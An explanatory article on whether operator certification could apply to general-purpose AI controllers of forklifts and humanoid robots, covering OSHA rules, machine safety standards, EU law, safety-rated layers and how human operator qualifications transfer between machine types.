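# Certifying AI Agents to Operate Physical Equipment Across Tasks and Machine Types

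## Operator certificates and general-purpose robot controllers

Operator certification is a formal finding that a person has completed the training and passed the tests needed to operate a particular kind of machine. Forklift drivers, crane operators, train drivers and pilots all work under some form of it. Since about 2023, companies have been trying out AI software that does similar work in warehouses and factories, and developers intend some of that software to run many kinds of machine. The law mostly treats the software as part of the machine it runs. It is an open question whether the certification system for human operators could also be used, wholly or in part, for this software.

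Suppose a warehouse worker is qualified on a counterbalance forklift, the common kind with a heavy weight at the back to offset the load, and the manager wants the worker to switch to a reach truck, a narrower machine whose forks slide out to get at high racking. Before the worker can take over, US rules require the employer to give training in whatever is different about the new truck, watch the worker drive it, and decide that the worker is competent. The manager also wants a reach truck driven by an AI model that has been doing the worker's old job on a driverless counterbalance truck. An engineer copies the software across, connects the cameras and motors, and the truck moves. The operator rules are about people, so they prescribe no training, test or signature for the model's switch.

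### From training to renewal

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, makes the rules for both forklift and crane operators. Its *Powered Industrial Trucks (Forklift) » Training Assistance* sets out the steps for forklifts, and its *Operator training, certification, and evaluation* sets out the steps for cranes on construction sites. The steps come in much the same order, but the rules on who does the testing differ considerably.

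| Step | Forklift | Construction crane |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Formal instruction and practical exercises; trainees drive only under direct supervision | Formal and practical instruction; a trainer watches the trainee continuously, short breaks aside |
| Test | The employer evaluates the operator's driving; OSHA requires no outside examination | Written and practical tests, run by an accredited testing body, an audited employer program or a state or local licensing office |
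| Certificate | The employer's own record: the operator's name, the dates of training and evaluation, and who carried them out | A certificate for a type of equipment, or a type and capacity |
| Employer's authorisation | Follows from the same workplace evaluation | Needs a separate evaluation, on the assigned equipment and for the assigned work |
| Renewal | Evaluation at least every three years; refresher training after unsafe driving, an accident or near miss, a change of truck type or a relevant change in the workplace | Certificate lasts five years at most; retraining whenever the operator's performance points to a need |

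For cranes, OSHA says that holding an operator certificate "cannot, by itself, cause a person to be qualified". The employer must also see the operator demonstrate the necessary skill on the equipment, including its specific software, boom length and attachments, and must record the equipment's make, model and configuration. This kind of check is a worksite evaluation, in which the employer confirms that an operator can do the assigned work on the assigned machine at that site. In its explanation of the crane rule, OSHA uses "qualification" for the whole sequence of training, certifying and evaluating.

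A crane operator can carry a certificate from an accredited testing body to the next employer, but that employer has to do its own evaluation. British lift-truck training makes a similar distinction. *Lift-truck training*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes basic training and then training specific to the truck and the job, both away from production, followed by "familiarisation" on the job under close supervision. As HSE's *Lift Trucks* points out, there is no state training system like the one for road drivers, so much of the responsibility falls on the employer.

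For a human operator, someone vouches for general competence on a type of machine, and the employer vouches that the operator can handle a particular truck, floor and load. With an AI controller, this work would probably be split among the developer who makes it, the integrator who fits it to a machine and a site, and the employer who puts it to work among its staff. The developer could conceivably supply evidence of general competence, but it is hard to see how it could vouch for the controller's performance on a floor the developer has never visited.

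### Certifying the driver and certifying the machine

Machine certification is a formal finding that a product meets safety requirements for its intended use, whoever or whatever controls it. A forklift, for example, needs sound brakes, a stable mast and a plate stating its capacity. A warehouse needs both machine and operator certification because either the machine or the operator can fail without the other. A sound forklift can still tip over if the driver takes a corner too fast with the load raised, and careful driving cannot make up for brakes that do not work.

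An AI controller is software built on a learned model that decides how a physical machine moves or works. It is generally sold inside the machine, so it looks like a component. Robot safety standards treat it as one, and call for manufacturers and integrators to assess the machine for its intended use. This is reasonable for a robot that does one job, because the manufacturer can describe the job and an assessor can check the machine against that description.

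This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose controller, where one model serves many tasks or machines. The controller's intended use changes whenever the employer assigns it a new task, possibly on a machine the developer has never tried. Safe lifting also depends heavily on skills such as judging whether a load is stable or whether someone is about to step out from behind the racking. A brake test does not measure these skills, which operator rules assess in people and OSHA's crane rule describes as the ability "to recognize and avert risk".

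Operator certification also suits a general-purpose controller poorly. An examiner who passes a crane operator certifies one person, whose abilities will be much the same a few days later. A developer can copy a model into a thousand machines overnight and replace it with a new version the following week. On OSHA's forklift record, a software version number could replace the operator's name, but it is less clear what a training date would prove, since the developer's training may not have involved a forklift.

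### How a general-purpose controller works

Engineers call AI that perceives, decides and acts through a physical device "embodied AI". *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel at an automotive engineering congress, describes how the software is usually divided: perception software interprets the sensors, planning software works out possible actions, control software executes the movement, and monitoring software looks for faults. The paper also reports that the industry is moving towards end-to-end models, in which one learned system does much of this at once. It says these models need more testing after development because people can see less of how they reach decisions.

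A common end-to-end design for general-purpose robots is the vision-language-action model. Its inputs are the current camera images, an instruction in ordinary words ("put the blue tote on the conveyor") and usually the positions of the robot's joints. Software splits the images and text into small pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and feeds them all to a neural network of the same broad family as those behind chatbots. The network outputs a short series of movement commands that specify where each joint or gripper should be over the next second or less. Motor controllers carry out the commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

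A general-purpose robot controller learns tasks such as picking up a tote from examples, not from hand-written rules. Many of the examples are recordings of people steering robots through a task by remote control, and the model often starts from a network already trained on large amounts of text and pictures. This training gives some hope that the controller will generalize, since a model that has learned something about what a tote is may be able to handle one it has never handled before. But because the controller's behavior is learned, an inspector cannot find a specific part of the software that makes the robot operate carefully.

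For longer jobs, some systems add a language model as a planner. Given the job of clearing a pallet, the planner breaks it into steps and sends them one at a time to the vision-language-action model. Such a system can fail by choosing the wrong step or by carrying out the right one badly, and a box-handling test would probably catch only the second kind of failure.

The AI controller should sit above a safety-rated layer of separate, conventionally certified sensors and logic that stop or limit the machine whatever the controller commands. A typical example is a laser scanner that slows the machine when a person comes within a set distance and stops it when the person comes closer. Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the two-legged Digit robot, is adding similar external protection to its next model. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier,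 2026) describes a pendant from FORT Robotics that lets a person halt a robot immediately, and systems that alert the robot to hazards beyond those its own sensors detect.

Engineers can certify a layer like this by ordinary methods because it is simple, but that simplicity also means it doesn't cover a good part of an operator's job. For example, a scanner that can stop a truck short of a pedestrian will not detect that the truck is about to set two tonnes on a shelf built to hold one.

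Everything above the safety-rated layer also depends on the embodiment, meaning the body the controller runs, including its arms, wheels or legs, sensors, grippers and dynamics (how it accelerates, sways and responds to a load). Different bodies move differently in response to the same command and capture different images of the same scene. Li and colleagues say, for example, that a model trained on simulated high-definition images will fail on a robot whose camera delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. Engineers can often fix this mismatch by rescaling the images, but differences in arm length or load are harder to correct.

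### What is at work in late 2026

Analysts disagree about how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026, and disagree more about where the robots went. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites the market researcher IDC's estimate of close to 25,000, with around 30% going into real-world work and the rest to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports a little over 22,000, with 13% in manufacturing and 5% in warehousing and logistics. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100, with more than 70% in "industrial and commercial" uses. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* attributes that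 70% share to the research firm SAG.

The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Counterpoint's industrial shares and its 19% for service and guidance work total only 37%, so SAG presumably counts as commercial many machines that Counterpoint classifies as entertainment or data collection. Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful here because it lists warehousing separately, at 5% of 22,000 robots, or about 1,100 worldwide.

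Not all of the humanoids shipped will be in use. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites remarks to Bloomberg by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but that only the low thousands were in use. The shipment figures also do not distinguish humanoids that run a general-purpose model from those that run a narrow learned model or a largely scripted routine.

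Digit probably has the best-documented record in a warehouse. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes it lifting plastic totes off mobile robots and setting them on conveyors at a site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the contract logistics company GXO. GXO, and not only the manufacturer, Agility, says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there. But Nexithon Technologies found that neither company had published the hours, the hourly rate or how often a person had to step in, and that Agility's slides listed three robots at GXO. A total of 100,000 totes averages just under 120 a day over the 28 months from the commercial agreement of June 2024 to October 2026.

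Boston Dynamics says its whole fleet of Stretch robots, which are built for a single job, unloads about 800,000 cases a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). At that rate, the fleet would pass Digit's published total in less than a day.

Agility's wider claims are less well supported. The company reports 2025 sales of $1.8 million, more than 65,000 operating hours and deployment at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Nexithon Technologies describes the nine as "committed" facilities, a weaker claim than deployment. It also notes that the parts maker Schaeffler counts three Digit robots in its US plants, while Agility's slides show eight. Agility names Amazon among its customers, but when the technology news site GeekWire asked whether Amazon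 was an active customer, a spokesperson replied that the two companies had "completed multiple pilots" and hoped to work together again on the next model.

The evidence from car factories is similar. Figure AI's robots spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts before Figure retired them. Sellers says each of these deployments covers one task in one controlled area. Chinese manufacturers, which IDC estimates built about 95% of humanoids in the first half of the year, have robots on production lines for electronics and car components. Nexithon Technologies describes the factory work there as narrow too, though in one eight-hour trial a robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error.

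The large numbers are for orders and plans. Agility advertises more than $300 million in committed orders for Digit 5, due in 2027. GeekWire found in the fine print that this is one contract for 1,000 robots over three years, conditional on Agility reaching certain milestones. Nexithon Technologies adds that the customer is a related party and that Agility has built about ten of the robots so far. GXO intends to put Digit into two more US warehouses from early 2027, starting with the current model (EconoTimes, *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027*, 2026). *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst has said upcoming versions will be able to work alongside people, which suggests that the present ones mostly work apart from them.

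GXO's other big plan is with Apptronik, the maker of a humanoid called Apollo. The companies have signed only a letter of intent for the 1,000 robots mentioned in November 2026 headlines. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the plan is to run trials in live warehouses from 2027, begin deployment in North America late that year, and deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years if the trials succeed. Apollo reached 96% of a human benchmark in warehouse test tasks such as kitting (gathering the parts for an order), according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). That figure doesn't measure performance over a full shift in a working aisle. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has told investors that humanoids have not yet produced a clear return.

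Even so, the Apptronik trials are closer to the case of the worker and the reach truck than anything at Flowery Branch is. The trials will test one kind of robot on several tasks, including picking, packing, sorting and moving cases, and GXO and Apptronik will assess each use separately against productivity, safety and operating targets. This amounts to a worksite evaluation, except that the robot's supplier helps set the standard for passing.

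## Which safety rules apply when no human is driving

A warehouse worker needs training and an evaluation before operating a reach truck, but an AI model seems to need neither. Whether US law has this gap depends on who counts as an operator under OSHA's forklift rules and which other rules apply when no human is driving.

### OSHA's forklift rules and the driverless truck

OSHA's forklift standard covers "powered industrial trucks", and the definition does not mention a driver. When it revised the training rules, OSHA (1998) cited a 1969 industry standard that defined such a truck as a mobile vehicle with its own power, used for moving, lifting or stacking material. In a letter about golf cars, OSHA explained that whether the standard covers a vehicle depends on the vehicle's design, not on how people use it. A driverless counterbalance truck still has the design of a forklift, so it is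 probably a powered industrial truck, and OSHA's inspection and maintenance requirements probably apply to it.

The training rules in paragraph (l) of 29 CFR 1910.178 concern operators. The employer must ensure that each operator "is competent to operate a powered industrial truck safely", as shown by completing the training and evaluation. If a truck has no operator, the employer has nobody to train. Before the revision, the rule allowed "only trained and authorized operators" to operate a truck, as OSHA (1976) quoted it in a letter about drivers' eyesight. A strict reader might have concluded that driverless trucks were illegal.

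A search found no OSHA interpretation of how paragraph (l) applies to a driverless truck. MH&L News' *See Safety through OSHA's Eyes* (2011), by Russ Wood of the safety-equipment maker Omron STI, argues that OSHA wrote the standard for trucks with drivers. In Wood's view, the operator training rules would apply only to "convertible" trucks, which can run by themselves but also have controls for a person. Wood's employer sells the kind of equipment the article recommends, and the article is 15 years old, but this reading fits the text of the rule. Under it, a worker who takes the controls of a convertible truck to free it from a tight aisle needs the same training as any other driver.

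Wood also found that OSHA had no rules on how driverless vehicles should control their travel, what warning devices they need or how they should keep their loads stable. OSHA did not require training for the people who walk among them, either. According to the safety-training vendor Weekly Safety, OSHA has no standard specific to robotics.

In a letter about earth-moving machines fitted with forks, OSHA noted that equipment outside the forklift standard may come under other standards or the general duty clause. This clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. An inspector could presumably use it against an employer whose driverless truck kept hitting the racking beside a walkway. But the clause doesn't prescribe any test that the AI controller must pass before the truck enters service.

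### What the machine standards cover

Most of the detailed requirements for driverless machines come from standards that industry committees write. These standards are generally voluntary in the United States, though OSHA can cite them as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard.

| Standard | Machines covered | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks and the systems they belong to | Leaves out trucks on rails and trucks under remote control |
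| ANSI/ITSDF B56.5 | Guided industrial vehicles, and the automated functions of trucks that people also drive | Leaves out vehicles on rails |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robot arms (Part 1) and the work cells around them (Part 2) | Leaves out medical, military and consumer robots |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, including those that carry an arm | Has separate parts for manufacturers, integrators and users |
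| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Industrial robots that have to balance actively to stay upright | Leaves out public places, freezers, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as acids |

A driverless reach truck comes under ISO 3691-4 or, in the United States, B56.5, which Wood says also covers training for people who work near the vehicles. A robot arm bolted to the floor comes under ISO 10218. If an integrator mounts the arm on a wheeled base, R15.08 applies too. According to SupplyChainBrain, the three parts of R15.08 give guidance to manufacturers, integrators and users respectively. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing its own standard for industrial mobile robots. It excludes forklifts, which come under ISO 3691-4, and balancing robots, which come under ISO 25785-1.

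The standard for two-legged robots such as Digit and many other humanoids is therefore still being written. In June 2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft open for consultation. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. Novanta, a components maker in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication in about mid-2028. GXO's plans for Digit and Apollo both start in 2027, so the robots will probably be at work before the standard is published. The draft is only Part 1, which covers the robot itself. ISO plans a Part 2 on fitting such robots into particular applications, where a general-purpose controller raises most of its difficulties.

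Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found a similar lag between the technology and the safety standards. China may move faster. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards for humanoids, including mechanical and electrical safety standards. These are still plans to write standards, with a week for comments, but they could matter well beyond China because Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids on the market. One of the planned standards, on ethical design, would require each robot to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. That code would identify the robot's body, but a certificate for an AI controller would also have to identify the version of the model running on it.

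All these standards have the same problem. They classify machines by physical design, including whether they have forks, an arm or wheels, and whether they fall over when the power goes off. When an engineer copies a model from a reach truck to a humanoid, a different standard applies to the machine, but neither standard covers the model itself.

### European law from January 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets legally binding basic safety requirements for machines in the European Union. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation defines an operator as the "person or persons" who install, operate, adjust, clean, repair or move a machine, so an AI controller cannot be one. Legally, the controller is part of the machine's control system, which the manufacturer must show is safe.

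The Regulation has extra requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". These systems must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must also enable it to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year.

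A general-purpose robot has no obvious "defined task", and even the definition of machinery refers to parts joined "for a specific application". A humanoid manufacturer could comply by listing the jobs it foresees, such as kitting and moving totes, and restricting the robot to them. Any other job would then require a new risk assessment and might also trigger the Regulation's rules on substantial modification.

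Manufacturers of most machines assess their own products and attach the CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU requirements. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A neural network that spots pedestrians and stops a truck could fall into either category, depending on whether its maker sells it separately or built into the truck. If it is built in, the assessor has to examine only that system. Forklifts and industrial robots are not among the six categories, and neither is the software that steers them, unless it ensures a safety function.

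The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A developer might argue that a model is not evolving if it stopped learning before it left the laboratory. Cristal Standards (2025) takes the opposite view, on the grounds that what a learned system can do matters more than when it learned to do it. The answer could decide whether a pedestrian detector needs an outside assessor. It matters less for a general-purpose controller that sits above a conventional safety-rated layer, because that layer ensures safety and the controller can therefore stay out of both categories.

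The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also going to cover AI in machines. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, instead moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must now write the Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements include risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. For about 18 months before that date, the Machinery Regulation may apply without them. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organization concerned with occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganizing the obligations without dropping them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

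A forklift's AI controller may not count as high-risk even after that. The amended AI Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of automation but includes AI whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. A controller that could drop a pallet on someone seems to qualify. But for products like these, the AI is high-risk only if the product must also undergo a third-party assessment, which a driverless forklift with an ordinary laser scanner generally doesn't need. The controller could therefore be a safety component and still escape the high-risk requirements, though the Commission or a court may read the text differently. That uncertainty gives a manufacturer planning a product for 2027 some reason to keep AI out of the safety functions.

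### How a safety-rated layer contains a controller

The safety-rated layer handles a few decisions instead of the AI controller. The controller can request any speed, but a separate certified circuit measures how fast the wheels are turning and cuts the drive if they exceed a limit. A laser scanner scans a horizontal plane just above the floor. Engineers mark out a zone in front of the truck, called a protective field, and the truck brakes when anything enters it. People nearby can also press an emergency stop button. The AI model cannot override any of these circuits, so they still work if it has misclassified a person as a stack of cartons.

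The protective field must be at least as long as the distance the truck needs to stop. If the truck moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at a steady rate *a*, it travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before stopping. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the truck travels 0.6 metres before it starts braking and 2 metres while braking, or 2.6 metres in all. At half that speed it needs 0.8 metres, so engineers often use a larger outer field that slows the truck and a smaller inner one that stops it. The fields also need a margin for worn brakes, heavy loads and people walking towards the truck.

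Engineers rate safety functions like these by performance level, on a scale from a to e. Level d is the usual level for detecting people in the path of a driverless truck. At this level, the function should fail dangerously between once every ten million hours and once every million hours. A thousand trucks each running 5,000 hours a year would total 5 million hours, so the function might fail dangerously between once every two years and five times a year across the fleet. A failure would cause an injury only if someone were in the truck's path.

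An engineer can estimate a figure like this for a scanner and its wiring because the parts have known failure rates. A vision-language-action model has no comparable list of parts, and it can fail even when every component is working, because the scene in front of it is unlike anything in its training.

### The case for keeping AI out of safety

In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026), Michael Bearman makes the strongest case for relying on a separate safety layer. According to MarketScale, he is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots. He accepts AI for planning routes and steering around congestion, but says that it behaves unpredictably in unusual situations and that people may be unable to explain its decisions afterwards. An error comparable to a chatbot inventing a citation could injure someone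 if it happened in a 3,000-pound vehicle. Bearman therefore wants the system that stops the robot to follow defined logic that engineers can verify, and to work even when the navigation software has misread the scene or crashed.

Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, draws a similar distinction between a machine that is "clever on average" and one that is safe in the worst case (Robotics & Automation News, *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, 2026). A truck that performs well on average can still injure the person in front of it when it fails.

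A scanner that stops the truck would be worth having even if the AI controller made fewer mistakes than any human in the warehouse, because the controller could still make some that nobody foresaw. Keeping the scanner separate from the controller also lets the developer improve the model without redesigning the part that protects people.

Still, "never" is stricter than European law or the technical literature. IBF Solutions describes a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that sets out methods for using AI within safety-related functions, and the Machinery Regulation provides a way to assess them. Such functions could improve safety. A scanner near the floor cannot tell a person from a carton and may miss someone leaning into the truck's path from a ladder. A learned detector might recognize the person in both cases. Engineers could add one alongside the scanner and let either stop the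 truck, which would give people more protection without relying on the AI. This would probably address Bearman's main concern, though it would still break his rule.

It is less clear whether the layer is enough by itself. The approach assumes that the machine has a safe state, usually standing still, and that simple sensors can detect when the machine should enter it. This assumption is good for a wheeled truck approaching a pedestrian but much weaker in some other cases.

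### When stopping is not safe

Bearman points out that a wheeled warehouse robot stops in place when it loses power, but a two-legged humanoid falls over, possibly onto a worker or across an exit. He says humanoids weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms). If the centre of mass of a robot that heavy drops by 75 centimetres, the fall releases about 500 joules, roughly as much as a 25-kilogram sack dropped from 2 metres. A standards study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) called stability the "critical bottleneck" for humanoids and the area where safety validation is most urgent.

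On most industrial machines, the emergency stop either cuts the power immediately or brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A humanoid would need the second kind, so that it could kneel or sit down before losing power. It can't do that without a working balance controller, which then becomes part of the safety function. Many walking robots now use learned models to balance. In those robots, AI would be performing part of the safety function, and in the EU the balance controller might well need a third-party assessment.

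A designer could avoid this with conventional balance software or a frame that catches the robot. The warehouse could also put up a fence to keep everyone beyond falling distance. The fence is the easiest of these options to certify, but it would prevent humanoids from working alongside people.

Stopping can also be dangerous when a truck is handling a load. If a reach truck is sliding a pallet onto a shelf 8 metres up when a pedestrian walks into its protective field, it stops with the pallet half on the shelf. The pedestrian is safe from the wheels but may be standing under an unstable load. A human driver would warn the pedestrian to stay clear, look at the pallet and decide whether to push it in or pull it back.

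Under the Machinery Regulation, nothing a machine holds may fall, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. A gripper that stays closed without power can satisfy both requirements for a carton. Such a gripper doesn't help much with a load that is dangerous to leave in place, such as a crucible of molten metal over a walkway. The draft standard for balancing robots does not cover such hazards.

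Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposes that automation teams define approved "exit states" for when a robot loses its authorization to act. For the reach truck, the rule might be to hold the forks still, sound an alarm and wait for a person. This seems practical for a machine with one job, because engineers can work out when an interruption would be dangerous. With a general-purpose controller, they would have to repeat that analysis for every new task. They could instead let the controller choose how to finish, but then its judgment would be part of the safety function.

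### Wrong actions that the safety layer permits

In the last kind of failure, nothing triggers the machine to stop. Bearman reports that in 2018 a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured an aerosol can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. According to Bearman, the robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. A lower speed limit or a longer protective field would probably not have helped.

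Bearman uses the accident to argue for assessing the risks at each site before installing a robot. An assessor might well have caught the risk in this case, because the warehouse had a record of the products it stocked. But the accident is also evidence that the safety-rated layer is not sufficient. With a general-purpose controller, the assessor would have to consider both what is on the shelves and what the controller might do with it. For example, it might put a leaking drum next to food or leave a pallet in front of a fire door, even while moving at walking pace with nobody within 5 metres.

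Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong. The article draws on Erikk Cass of iMerit, who says that robots need to learn from each failure and unexpected situation, as developers of self-driving cars have spent over a decade getting their vehicles to do. Near misses that end in a clean stop would be useful for this learning, but a certifier who checks only that the robot stopped in time would count them as successes.

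Machine certification can establish that a driverless reach truck has sound brakes, keeps to its speed limit and stops for a person in its path. It doesn't establish that the AI controller will notice a split pallet, or recognize a situation it can't handle and wait for help. A human driver's trainer and employer are supposed to check these abilities. For an AI controller above a conventional safety-rated layer, the only checks may be those that its developer and the truck's manufacturer choose to do.

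## How human certificates carry over between machine types

A forklift driver who changes trucks rarely has to retrain from scratch. Most of what the driver knows still applies, and the trainer has to identify what doesn't. US rules leave that judgement to the employer for forklifts. For airliners, the manufacturer and the regulator make it before any airline pilot flies the new model. For heavy lorries, the licensing authority bases its decision on the vehicle the driver brought to the test. Anyone certifying a general-purpose AI controller would also have to decide when competence on one machine counts on another.

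### A new make or a new type of forklift

OSHA's training rule lists truck-related topics, including controls, steering, visibility, capacity and stability. It also lists workplace-related topics, including floor surfaces, ramps, narrow aisles and the loads the driver will handle. The employer must train a new driver on every topic that applies. When an experienced driver changes trucks, the employer has to work out which topics to teach again. OSHA explained how to do this in several letters replying to questions in 1999.

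The employer first decides whether the new truck is a different type. When a safety professional asked what "type" meant, OSHA (1999) gave examples but no general definition. A sit-down counterbalanced truck, a rough-terrain forklift and a front/side loader that lifts the operator along with the load are three different types, and a driver needs training and evaluation for each.

If the new truck is the same type from another manufacturer, the driver needs no more training unless one of the listed topics differs for that truck. For example, OSHA (1999) told the American Trucking Associations in October that where capacity is the only significant difference, a driver trained on the larger truck needs training only on the lower capacity of the smaller one. A driver used to a truck rated for 3 tonnes has to learn that the new one may tip forward under a load the old one carried easily, but doesn't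 have to relearn steering.

OSHA (1999) told an equipment company that when a driver moves to a new type of truck, the kind and amount of refresher training depend on how its characteristics differ from those of the trucks the driver already operates. Once an employer has trained, evaluated and certified a driver on several types, the driver can switch among them without a refresher. OSHA applies much the same reasoning to moves between sites.

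A driver who has used the same truck for years also needs instruction in the hazards a new attachment creates. OSHA's *Powered Industrial Truck Operator Training* (1998), the notice that introduced the present rule, describes, for example, attachments that grip a drum and turn it over to empty it.

The letters set slightly different thresholds for how much trucks must differ before an operator needs more training. Early in October 1999, OSHA's compliance directorate wrote that training depends on whether the trucks differ on "any one or more" of the truck-related topics. Two weeks later, in OSHA's *Powered Industrial Truck Training* (1999), the construction directorate set the threshold at "significant differences that could affect the safe use of the truck". A lift lever on the other side of the steering wheel would call for some training under the first wording, but under the second an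 employer could decide that any driver would quickly get used to it. The rule does not require anyone outside the company to review that decision.

Whether the forklift rule applies depends on a machine's design, so it doesn't cover drivers of wheel loaders fitted with forks, even if they move the same pallets as a rough-terrain forklift. OSHA recommended that employers give these drivers the forklift training anyway.

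### Tip-overs and negative transfer

When a sit-down truck starts to tip over, the driver's natural reaction is to jump clear. A driver who jumps lands in the path of the overhead guard, the steel frame that protects against falling loads, and it crushes the driver's head, neck or back. Trainers should therefore teach drivers of sit-down trucks to stay in the seat and lean away from the fall. OSHA says the driver of a stand-up truck should usually step out backwards instead. The truck falls sideways, so a driver who leaves by the rear is out of the guard's path.

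Overturning forklifts caused 41 of the 170 deaths in a federal count for 1991 and 1992, more than any other kind of accident. An OSHA review of 53 fatal cases from 1980 to 1986 found that a tipping vehicle had crushed the victim in 22. These figures suggest that what a driver does in a tip-over matters a good deal, though they predate the present training rule and don't show how many of the victims had tried to jump.

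Drivers are taught to stay in a sit-down truck that tips over but to get off a stand-up one. A warehouse worker who moves from a counterbalance truck to a reach truck may well face this change, because reach truck drivers in US warehouses usually stand. A truck can tip over in a second or two, which leaves the driver little time to remember which kind it is. Moving from a stand-up truck to a sit-down one is probably more dangerous, because both habit and instinct will then push the driver to get off.

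Psychologists call it negative transfer when something learned on one task makes a person do worse on another. Positive transfer, in which earlier learning helps, is more common. One way to measure transfer is to compare training times. If novices need *N* hours to reach the required standard on a new truck, and drivers with experience of another truck need *X* hours, the transfer is (*N* − *X*)/*N*. If novices need 20 hours and experienced drivers need 8, the transfer is 60%. If the experienced drivers need 24 hours because they have so much to unlearn, the transfer is −20%.

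An average like this can hide the most dangerous differences. Experienced drivers might reach the standard in less than half the time, which would show strong positive transfer, but still do the wrong thing when the truck tips over. A practical test is unlikely to reveal the problem because it won't involve tipping a truck over, so the trainer has to know about the difference beforehand and teach it.

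Car drivers bring unsuitable habits to forklifts too. OSHA notes that a forklift steers with its rear wheels, balances differently from a car and may carry a load that blocks the driver's view ahead. A driver who steers it like a car will swing the back end out and may hit the racking or a colleague. A car licence therefore doesn't exempt anyone from forklift training, and the industry standard that OSHA quoted in 1998 listed the similarities and differences between forklifts and cars among the subjects to teach.

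### How aviation grades differences

To captain a large or jet-powered aircraft in the United States, a pilot needs a type rating, a permanent endorsement on the pilot's certificate for a particular make and type. Under US regulations, a type includes later modifications that "do not change its handling or flight characteristics". Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep the handling the same when they update an old model, because existing pilots can then move to the new version with a short course on what has changed, called differences training. Forklift refresher training for a new type of truck is a less formal version of this.

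The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, convenes a Flight Standardization Board to decide how much of this training pilots need. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) sets out the current method. The manufacturer names a base aircraft, which the pilots already fly, and a candidate aircraft, then lists their differences in tables. Each row describes one difference in design or manoeuvre and records whether it changes flight characteristics or procedures. It also gives a training level and a checking level, each from A to E.

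| Level | Minimum training | Check after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | Self-study, such as a bulletin or a revised manual page | None at the time; later routine checks include the difference |
| B | Aided instruction, such as a lecture or computer course | A check on the particular task or system |
| C | Practice on a device that can teach individual systems | A check on particular manoeuvres or systems, using a suitable device |
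| D | Practice on a device that reproduces flight manoeuvres in real time | A check on the differences in a realistic flight scenario |
| E | Training in a high-grade full flight simulator or the aircraft | Normally a full proficiency check |

In the FAA's sample tables, a cockpit display that starts its take-off guidance at a 12-degree angle instead of 8 gets Level A for both training and checking, because the pilot only has to read about the change. A new way of tuning the radios gets Level C for training, because the pilot has to practise it, but only Level A for checking. A new speedbrake with variable positions changes how the aircraft flies and gets Level D for both.

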